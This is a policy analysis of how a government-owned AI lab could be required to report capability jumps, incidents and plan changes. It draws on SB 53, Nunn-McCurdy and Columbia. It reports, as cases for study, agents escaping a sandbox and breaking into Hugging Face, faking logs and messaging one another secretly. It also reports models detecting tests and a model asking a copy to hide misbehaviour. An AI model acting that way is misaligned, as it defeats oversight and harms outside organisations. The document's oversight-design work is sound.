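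Before Astra's launch, OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A lab that made the same change between two reports would record a rise of 25 points even though the model was the same. TNW made a similar mistake when it covered Astra's launch. It admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

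A higher test score that comes from a better harness can still reflect a real gain in ability. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the practical progress in AI during 2025 came from better harnesses for programming. If anyone with access to a model can triple its score by changing two settings, governments face the higher level of ability. The lab should therefore repeat its tests whenever it improves the tools around a model, even if it has not trained a new one.

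METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this measure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The practice is sensible for measuring honest work but less so for warning of danger, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at hacking. METR did not consider any of the three time-horizon estimates robust. Even the lowest had a range of 5 to 40 hours, and the middle one ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours. A charter could make a high rate of cheating reportable without requiring a settled time-horizon estimate.

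Whether a model counts as a surprise can also depend on the required success rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* places Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend for tasks that a model completes half the time, but on or slightly below it for tasks completed 80 per cent of the time. Broad indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score, don't solve the problem. Anthropic's index showed a large jump for Claude Mythos Preview, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may optimise its models for its internal benchmarks and so inflate their scores.

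Whoever chooses between these conventions may be influenced by their own interests. OpenAI was selling a model, so it had a reason to prefer the harness that gave the higher score. A director who hoped to avoid sending a notice would prefer the one that gave the lower score. The member governments should choose before training, when nobody yet knows which convention will help whom.

### Models that recognise a test

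All of these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test may give the answers that evaluators hope to see. METR found that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

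Neither account describes a model deliberately failing a hacking test, so the evidence is more relevant to tests of behaviour than to tests of ability. But a model that held back could keep its score under any threshold, including one set by a forecast. If it held back consistently, staff would forecast low scores for its successors too, and even the lower half of the forecast band would not reveal the problem.

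Good results also become harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A trigger based only on bad results would miss that change.

One partial remedy is to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary work. Suppose a model breaks security rules in none of 1,000 tests but in six of 1,000 similar jobs for the lab's own staff. If it were equally likely to break them in both settings, all six violations would occur in the ordinary jobs about one time in 64 by chance. The charter could require management to report a gap that large. OpenAI already tests its models and monitors them during training and internal use, so the data for such a comparison could exist.

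The lab could also report how often a model's written reasoning mentions being in a test. This is reliable only while the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models on the content of their reasoning, because such training might teach them to hide their intentions. The lab could also use a second model to monitor the first, but in METR's (2026) experiments, whether the monitor detected a secret second task depended on the relative strength of the two models. A lab's newest model may be stronger than any model available to monitor it.

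### Skills that nobody tested

A list of tests can't cover a skill that nobody thought to test. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI tracks it on a fixed set of data. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear at around 0.7 and adds that "we may not be testing for them today."

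He proposes perplexity as a common measure for pacing AI development, and a lab could also use it as a trigger. Suppose the lab had to notify governments each time the best score fell by another 0.05, starting from 0.99. It would have reported at 0.94, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.79, so governments would have had a warning before the mathematical results arrived at 0.76. The warning would have indicated that new abilities were likely and that the lab should test more widely, but not that the new abilities would be in mathematics. Reports at steps in effective compute work similarly, but effective compute measures the inputs to a model, whereas perplexity measures one aspect of its performance.

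Pachocki lists several weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different data, though this would matter less in a single lab that always used the same set. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements near it may bring large gains in ability. Perplexity also ignores progress made after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to estimate how much this leaves out. Among models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the ability of the best such models. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the secret models of leading companies. If it did, a perplexity trigger would miss roughly half of progress.

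Some skills are hard to score even when staff think to test them. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, as Newsroom America recounts. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A computer can't mark such work as it can code or mathematics, so a mechanical trigger would need human judges. The forecast definition still works, because if staff forecast that a model will produce no useful designs, the first useful one is a surprise.

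A trigger without a numerical threshold could cover skills that a researcher discovers by accident. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities, including deception, weapons development and power-seeking. This would cover observations made outside any test, but someone would have to judge whether one odd conversation with a model amounts to evidence.

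### Who settles the measurement

Supporters of a fixed list would write the test conditions into the rule, including the harness, tools, reasoning setting, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. The rule would also require testing a version of the model without safeguards, since a model's refusal to attack a network is little evidence of whether it could. The lab would run each test twice, once under constant conditions that allow comparison with earlier models and once with the best set-up its staff can build. A notice would be due if either score crossed the threshold. Some detail will always be missing, so the charter could add that the highest score counts wherever the rule leaves a condition unspecified, which would give management a reason to help complete the list.

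Those who trust management would let it interpret the number. METR's report on Sol shows why this can help. METR could not measure Sol's time horizon reliably, but it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. A lab's staff could make the same kind of judgment with better information.

But management's explanations can be weak or self-serving. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey.

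A later dispute concerned a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point when AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then invited METR to check, and METR estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had probably been crossed.

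The wording allows both views. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the extra speed to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. It also matters which models count, because the acceleration is clear only if unreleased ones are included. The two months between Anthropic's statement and METR's estimate may also have made a difference. The dispute also shows that a threshold based on the rate of progress can trigger notification long after progress speeds up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the faster growth dates from October 2025, but METR published its estimate in November 2026. Evaluators need results from several models before they can tell a steeper trend from one unusually good model.

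Someone outside the lab could run the test instead, using tasks that neither management nor the model has seen. An outsider has less to gain from choosing a harness or scoring rule that gives a convenient result. But careful outside work can be slow, and the evidence may stay hidden from those who need it. METR spent eleven weeks on its investigation and disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Member governments would own the lab, so they could give themselves a right to unredacted reports.

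The delay is a reason to send the first notice before the outside test is finished. The lab could send its scores and management's explanation within 72 hours under the conditions in the charter, and the evaluator could repeat the test over the following weeks. If the evaluator's result differed, governments would receive both figures and a description of how each side obtained its figure.

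## Do incident and plan-change triggers catch the events that matter?

Incident triggers can miss important events. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to state officials, California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Incidents still look easier to define in advance than capability jumps, because whether a model has broken into another company's computers is a yes-or-no question.

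### How the breach fell outside SB 53

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other means. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

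At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The threshold is the definition of a "critical safety incident", and an event qualifies if it meets any one of four criteria. The table paraphrases them from *California SB 53 September 2025*, the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

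| Limb | How the breach compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control as possible causes, but nobody reported harm on this scale |
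| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no reported death or injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The first three limbs require harm, so they exclude the breach. Lawmakers chose this requirement deliberately. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A developer can therefore completely lose control of a model without having a reportable incident, as long as the model injures nobody.

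The fourth limb does not require harm. According to Mission Local, METR's report on the breach found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in this limb, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, while OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

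The state could still have had good reason to consider the limb unmet, because whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. Even so, the harm requirement explains more of the outcome, and the evaluation exclusion less, than the press coverage suggests.

California's whistleblower rules define "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly than its reporting rules do. In Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a theft of weights counts if it results in death, injury, or property damage or loss. A theft that causes only property damage or loss could therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules but not under the company's reporting duty. A joint lab's charter should use one definition for both.

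A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for a state that oversees private companies, but governments that own a lab would expect to be told if its models attacked someone. The governor's office added that the law could change as threats evolved. However, the annual review in AGORA's text of the law covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

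From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026, but if these known break-ins don't qualify as critical safety incidents, the first summary could be empty.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Kara, 2026), a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The EU Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when no one is injured, so OpenAI probably had to report this one, though companies may also notify regulators voluntarily. GovAI adds that the European rules do not require an independent investigation after a notice, or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another.

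### Proposed repairs

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behavior that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*; Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

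This description closely fits the Hugging Face breach but would miss many similar events. It would not cover the visa applications that Anthropic's models submitted, since the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems, or agents that escaped from a sandbox but did not leave OpenAI's own network. By October, both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the governor that incident reports should include cases where models evade safeguards or exceed their authority, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. That broader wording would also cover the visa applications.

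Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would change what counts as an incident. One would add near misses, and the other would add incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Adding near misses would make more difference in California. Under SB 53, developers are already asked to state whether an incident was associated with internal use, and the breach fell outside the first three parts of the law's definition because they require harm, whatever stage the models had reached. The other recommendation would still close a gap for unfinished models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model partway through training may not yet qualify.

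The other five recommendations concern what happens around a report. GovAI wants:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
- rules on which data developers must keep;
- trial safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly;
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out and share what they learn.

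Tracing would have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew it was under attack but not by whom.

In their November report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma." Governments may entrench ineffective policies if they respond to AI risks too early, but may leave society vulnerable if they wait. The report presents disclosure by companies as a way to gather evidence for later decisions. On that reasoning, near misses are especially valuable because they provide evidence before anyone is hurt. Singer and colleagues also write that California has yet to decide how to triage incident information.

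California's advisers reached a similar view in the same month. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that they recommended wider incident reporting with a much shorter deadline. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) notes that the proposals need legislation to become binding.

### Drawing a line around near misses

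No consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Near misses are especially hard to define, because there is no natural limit to what "could have" caused harm. Consider five versions of the Hugging Face episode, from the most serious to the least:

1. The agents break into Hugging Face.
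2. They reach the internet but attack nobody.
3. They exploit the flaw in the software service but stay inside OpenAI's network.
4. They find the flaw and do not use it.
5. An engineer finds the flaw before any agent does.

The first caused harm, though far less than it might have. Each of the others could have led to harm if something more had gone wrong, so the words "could have" exclude none of them. A lab that constantly tests hacking might produce events of the fourth kind every day. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body, argues that not every near miss should be reportable and that voluntary channels are better suited to early warning signs. The objection is sound, even though companies have an interest in keeping their legal duties narrow.

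A charter can answer it by requiring staff to write down, before each test, the limits they rely on to contain the model, such as a network boundary or an instruction to use only a practice website. Management would have to notify member governments whenever the model exceeded one of those limits without being told to. Under this rule, the first three versions of the episode would be reportable and the last two would not. Management would have had to report the real event while the agents were still inside OpenAI's network, if it had noticed them.

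The written test plan could also replace SB 53's exclusion for evaluations. KQED describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a multistep route to the wider internet. Under the charter, the route would be reportable because nobody had asked for it, but the escape would not be, since the researcher had requested it.

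This rule resembles the definition of a control incident in the federal guidance of October 2026, which is also based on significant uninstructed actions. Hoefer notes that the guidance does not treat actions directed by an adversary as the primary cause of a control incident. An adversary could direct a model through prompt injection, for example, by hiding instructions in material that the model reads. Member governments would want to know if a hostile state had taken control of the lab's agents in this way, so the charter should count those cases too.

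It is unclear how much warning such a rule would have given in 2026. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. It also cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If either event involved a model exceeding its limits, and OpenAI understood this at the time, a notice would have been due roughly two months before the breach. But METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that OpenAI let in to investigate, had to limit their work to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been, so their findings can't settle what OpenAI could have reported in the spring.

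Near-miss reports also create a risk for whoever writes them. A candid report may reveal what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and Hoefer warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors would find that information as useful as safety researchers would. The concern already applies to OpenAI, which California's attorney general sued in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. A joint lab might face fewer lawsuits, but its director could still lose their job over an embarrassing notice. The charter could adapt GovAI's safe harbour by barring the council from penalising anyone for errors they report on time, while still letting it punish concealment.

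### Changes of plan

A plan-change trigger can give member governments notice before anything goes wrong. The most relevant decisions are those to enlarge a training run, use a model for a new internal purpose, drop a safety commitment, pause a run, or cancel a release.

SB 53 already contains a trigger for dropped commitments. A large developer that materially modifies its safety framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

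For a joint lab, notice 30 days after a change to the safety framework would be too late, and the word "materially" lets management decide which changes count. The charter could instead require management to send the member governments every change to the framework two weeks before it takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side. Anyone can check whether the wording has changed, so this rule wouldn't depend on management's judgment.

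SB 53 is less useful on internal use. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, but AGORA's text defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A developer could therefore use a model in its own research for months without publishing a report, although a large developer must send the state periodic summaries of any risk assessments of internal use. A joint lab might never release its most capable models, and a trigger tied to release would then never apply to them.

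The same rule requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model but, oddly, not when it finds the model too dangerous to release. Reuters reported in September 2026, for example, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic and California's advisers have both proposed that AI developers disclose more about their internal use of AI. Anthropic told the state that companies should publish risk reports at least every six months, covering dangers from internal models that are substantially more capable than the public versions, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. The state's advisers would have developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports.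 It is easier to build a trigger around that figure than around a general risk report, because the lab can compare the figure with a plan.

### NASA's notices to Congress

American spaceflight offers a model of a plan trigger with numbers. Section 30104 of Title 51 of the United States Code requires NASA to give Congress a baseline for the cost and schedule of every major programme, meaning one with an estimated life-cycle cost above $250 million. The duty to warn then works in steps:

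1. The official responsible for a programme must alert NASA's Administrator on finding reasonable cause to believe that development is likely to cost at least 15 per cent more than the baseline, or that a milestone is likely to slip by six months or more.
2. Within 30 days, the official must explain the reasons in writing.
3. The Administrator has 15 days to send the explanation to Congress.
4. If the Administrator determines that development costs will exceed the baseline by more than 30 per cent, Congress must pass a law to continue the programme. Otherwise NASA has to stop spending on it 18 months after reporting the overrun, except to wind it up.

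Suppose a space telescope has a development baseline of $800 million and a planned launch in January 2029. The official must report the problem if they expect the cost to reach $920 million or the launch to slip to July 2029. If the expected cost passes $1.04 billion, the programme needs a new decision from Congress.

A joint lab could copy much of this structure. The duty begins when a named official expects an overrun, which may be long before the money is spent. Changes are measured against the same baseline, so larger ones can bring a more severe response. But "reasonable cause to believe" leaves the official room to be optimistic, so Congress gets early notice only if the official admits early that the plan is failing.

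An AI lab would need different variables. Cost growth and delay matter to Congress in themselves, but for a lab, a shorter schedule may be more worrying than a longer one because management may have cut testing time. Money is also a poor measure of danger, since better algorithms can make a model more capable at the same cost. The next table lists possible variables for numerical thresholds. The thresholds are invented, and drafters would need to adjust them with experience.

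| Plan variable | Baseline | Management must notify when it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Planned effective compute | An increase of 15% or more |
| Pace of training | Planned computation per week | Less than half the planned amount for a week |
| Release | Planned date | A change of 30 days in either direction, or no release |
| Safety testing | Planned tests and days of testing | The loss of any test, or of 20% of the days |
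| Internal use | Planned number of agents working without human review | Twice as many agents |
| Automated research | Planned share of computing power for AI agents that do AI research | A rise of 10 percentage points |

A trigger that tracks several variables is harder to evade than one that tracks a single variable. Suppose a plan provides for 40 days of testing and a release on 1 March. Management then moves the release to 10 February and cuts testing to 30 days. The release has moved by only 19 days, which is below the threshold for date changes, but management must still notify the governments because testing has been cut by a quarter.

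The second row covers pauses without using the word "pause". After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI temporarily paused part of its work on frontier models and slowed some training, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). If a charter required notice of a "pause", management could argue that a slowdown didn't count. A trigger based on the amount of computation per week would avoid that dispute.

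When the lab notifies member governments of a pause, they should do no more than ask for the reasons. A pause is usually a sign of caution, and a director who expects an emergency session after every pause has a reason to keep training. The reasons may also be the most valuable information governments receive. In July, KQED reports, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped from a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A government that had heard only of the pause would have learned about the escape by asking why.

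Some decisions have no obvious numerical threshold, such as letting a model that previously only wrote code manage the lab's security. For these, the charter could list sensitive permissions, such as the ability to change access controls, and require management to notify member governments the first time any model receives one.

### Four triggers and five events from 2026

The last table applies SB 53, the EU Code and the two proposed rules to five events. The near-miss rule requires a notice when a model exceeds a written limit without being instructed to, and the plan-change rule uses the variables above. The table assumes each company was a joint lab with a written baseline.

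| Event | SB 53 | EU Code | Near-miss rule | Plan-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Probably; OpenAI notified EU authorities | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | No | Probably, if the breaches were serious | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's models submit 20 visa applications to the State Department | No | Probably not, as there was no reported harm | Yes, if the test plan limited them to the practice form | No |
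| OpenAI pauses some frontier work and slows training | No | No | No | Yes, if training fell below half the planned pace |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No | Possibly, if the model exceeded a written limit in its tests | Yes |

SB 53 covers none of the five events, and the EU Code probably covers two. The near-miss rule covers the first three and perhaps the last, while the plan-change rule covers only the last two. A charter would need both rules to be sure of covering all five.

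This comparison makes the two proposed rules look better than they otherwise would, because they were worded here with knowledge of the events. The sample is also unusual because it contains only events that became public. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and the companies that the AI companies' agents had breached. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim. If a joint lab's model exceeded its limits without affecting anyone outside the lab, only the lab's own staff and systems could detect it.

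Both rules would also miss some dangerous developments. The model that unexpectedly broke into eight simulated power stations did not exceed any limit, because staff had asked it to try, and management had not changed any plan. The governments would hear of that result only if a capability trigger required it or someone judged that they should be told.

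## How events get defined away, and which rules prevent it

Management can follow every reporting rule and still leave member governments uninformed if it describes an event in a way that no trigger covers. It might enlarge the official plan just before a training run exceeds it, classify an escape as a known fault, or choose a measure that makes a result look ordinary. Some managers do this on purpose, and others do it because they no longer notice that anything is wrong.

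### Why silence can pay

In the simplest economic theory, hiding bad news doesn't work. Suppose the governments know that the lab's director has seen a test result and can prove what it was. A director with an excellent result would reveal it. The governments would then assume that a silent director had something worse, so a director with a merely good result would reveal it too. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until only a director with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that it requires disclosure to cost nothing and the recipients to know that the sender is informed.

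Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price without harming the business. In his model, investors can't be sure that a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one who has no news.

A simple version shows how much bad news stays hidden. A result can fall anywhere between 0 (alarming) and 1 (reassuring), with every value equally likely. Management has a result with probability p. It can reveal the result or stay silent, but it can't fake one. It wants the governments to think as well of the AI model as possible. If the governments hear nothing, they estimate the result at t, so management reveals any result above t and hides any below it.

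The governments know this, so their estimate has to be right on average. With probability 1 − p, management is silent because it has no result, and the expected value is ½. With probability pt, it is hiding a result below t, and the average of those results is t/2. This gives

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

which simplifies to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

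t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that management has a result | Results it hides | Share of silences that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The worst 41% | 29% |
| 90% | The worst 24% | 68% |
| 99% | The worst 9% | 90% |
| 100% | None | Not applicable |

On average, the governments interpret silence correctly. If management has a result 90 per cent of the time, they treat silence as a score of 0.24 instead of 0.5. But they can't tell whether a particular silence is dangerous or harmless, so they distrust a director who has nothing to report as much as one who is hiding something.

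Unlike the managers in Dye's model, who are free to stay silent, a lab's management would have a duty to report. But the governments can enforce that duty only if they can show that management had something to report, so management would be about as tempted to stay silent. The model also fits the evidence that American companies tended to withhold news of their worse cyberattacks.

Requiring a signed negative confirmation each quarter stops a director with a bad result from passing as uninformed by staying silent. If the director refuses to sign, the governments know that a result exists, so p rises to 1 and unravelling starts again. If the director has no result and signs, the governments' estimate rises from 0.24 to 0.5.

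The director can still lie. If the result is the worst possible, signing a false statement raises the governments' estimate from 0 to 0.5, so the penalty for lying has to outweigh that gain even if outsiders rarely expose a false statement. The director can also lower p by not running the tests, so the statement should list the tests the charter requires and when the lab ran each one.

Negative confirmation does not help much if sending notices harms management. Suppose the governments know that management has a result, but revealing it causes management a loss of c, perhaps because the council always interrupts training. Management then stays silent unless x − c is greater than the governments' estimate after silence, which is t/2. At the dividing line x = t, so t = 2c, and a loss of 0.1 keeps the worst 20 per cent of results hidden. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats Dye's uncertainty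 and this kind of disclosure cost, which need not be financial, as special cases of one model. The risk of such silence strengthens the case for a safe harbour for candid, timely notices.

### Moving the baseline under the Nunn-McCurdy Act

Since 1982 the Nunn-McCurdy Act has required the US Department of Defense to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises too far above its baseline. For years the threshold was 15 per cent above the current baseline, which the department could revise. According to a Department of Defense page on the rules, programmes avoided notices by setting a new baseline shortly before they reached the threshold.

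A lab could do the same with the planned size of a training run. In the table, the first plan is for 100 units of effective compute, and management must report any increase of 15 per cent or more.

| Revised plan | Increase over the previous plan | Increase over the first plan |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 14% | 14% |
| 130 | 14% | 30% |
| 148 | 14% | 48% |
| 168 | 14% | 68% |

The run grows by two thirds without a single notice.

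Congress closed this gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that a programme now has a "significant" breach if its unit cost is at least 15 per cent above the current baseline or 30 per cent above the original one. The breach is "critical" at 25 per cent above the current baseline or 50 per cent above the original. In the table, a second threshold of 30 per cent over the first plan would require a notice at the second revision.

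Eleven programmes that had not been in breach under the old rule were in significant breach under the new one. Some may not have been evading the old rule, since a programme may need a new baseline after a genuine restructuring. But in each case Congress had not received a notice that it later decided it wanted.

The new rule also had an exception: Congress let the department revise original baselines to match current ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reports that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone were both more than 50 per cent above their original baselines, but neither counted as a breach because of this exception. Under the later rules that the Congressional Research Service describes, the department can revise an original baseline only after a critical breach, and its own policy forbids changing a current baseline to avoid one. A more recent Congressional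 Research Service brief adds that the department must use the programme's next regular report to tell Congress about any revision.

Programmes can also change what they count. According to reports, the Marine Corps cut a planned order of AH-1Z helicopters from 105 to 58, and the programme manager said this was "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". The first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had cost growth of 22.9 and 24.0 per cent, but neither caused a breach because the law treated the whole class as one programme. A lab could similarly hide one oversized training run in the average for a family of models.

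For each training run separately, a joint lab should measure every change against both the current plan and the first plan the council approved. Only the council should be able to replace the first plan, and only after management has notified the member governments of the change. If management closes a project and restarts it under another name, the new project should inherit the old baseline.

The number of notices also depends on who is in charge. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counts 74 breaches in 47 programmes since 1997. Breaches were more common in 2001, 2005, 2006 and 2009, when the law or the presidential administration changed. One possible reason is that new officials have less to lose by reporting their predecessors' overruns. A charter could therefore give each new director 60 days to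 report inherited events without penalty.

### The foam strike that NASA did not class as an anomaly

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA had come to regard such strikes as routine.

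NASA's original design requirements did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris, but it shed foam. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, near where the tank joined the shuttle. NASA noticed three losses from this ramp between 1983 and 1992 and classed each one as an In-Flight Anomaly. That classification required a specific part of the organisation to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch.

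In October 2002 the shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of the foam ramp, about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which struck one of its booster rockets. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended classing this as an In-Flight Anomaly too. Managers instead assigned the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. The engineers' answer was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's scheduled launch on 10 November. Managers later moved the due date until after *Columbia*'s flight. The documents for *Columbia*'s readiness review did not discuss the foam loss, and the rules did not require them to, because managers had only assigned an action.

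The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considers the decision to keep flying one of the decisions most directly linked to the accident. If managers had classed the October strike as more serious, they might not have launched *Columbia*, or might have responded differently when foam hit it.

NASA's categories made the mistake easier to make. A problem was "in family" if NASA had experienced, analysed and understood it before. Foam loss became more familiar with every safe landing, and managers began to treat it as in family even though nobody had established why the foam came off. They also blurred the difference between an "accepted risk", which is a known danger that NASA tolerates, and an event that is "not a safety-of-flight issue", which poses no danger.

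Earlier safe landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The ramp had lost foam on six known flights before *Columbia*'s last, and NASA discovered two of those losses only after the accident. If each loss had had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would still have ended safely 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶).

Whoever chooses the starting date for a baseline can make a recurring problem look rare. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. Its calculation covered only the flights since the last known loss before October 2002, so it excluded all three earlier losses NASA knew about. The investigators later put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten.

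Managers were also under schedule pressure. NASA had promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date. The investigators thought this pressure appeared to have influenced the decision not to class the October strike as an anomaly.

An event should remain reportable however many times it has happened without harm. If models have escaped from a sandbox nine times and nobody was hurt, the tenth escape still exceeds a written limit. The charter should also not let management use a milder category, such as an "action", that allows work to continue without a notice. Finally, if a technical team recommends classing an event as reportable and management refuses, the refusal should be reported to the governments. This rule would have sent the photo group's recommendation about *Atlantis* outside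 the programme three months before *Columbia*'s launch.

### What counted as tenfold growth

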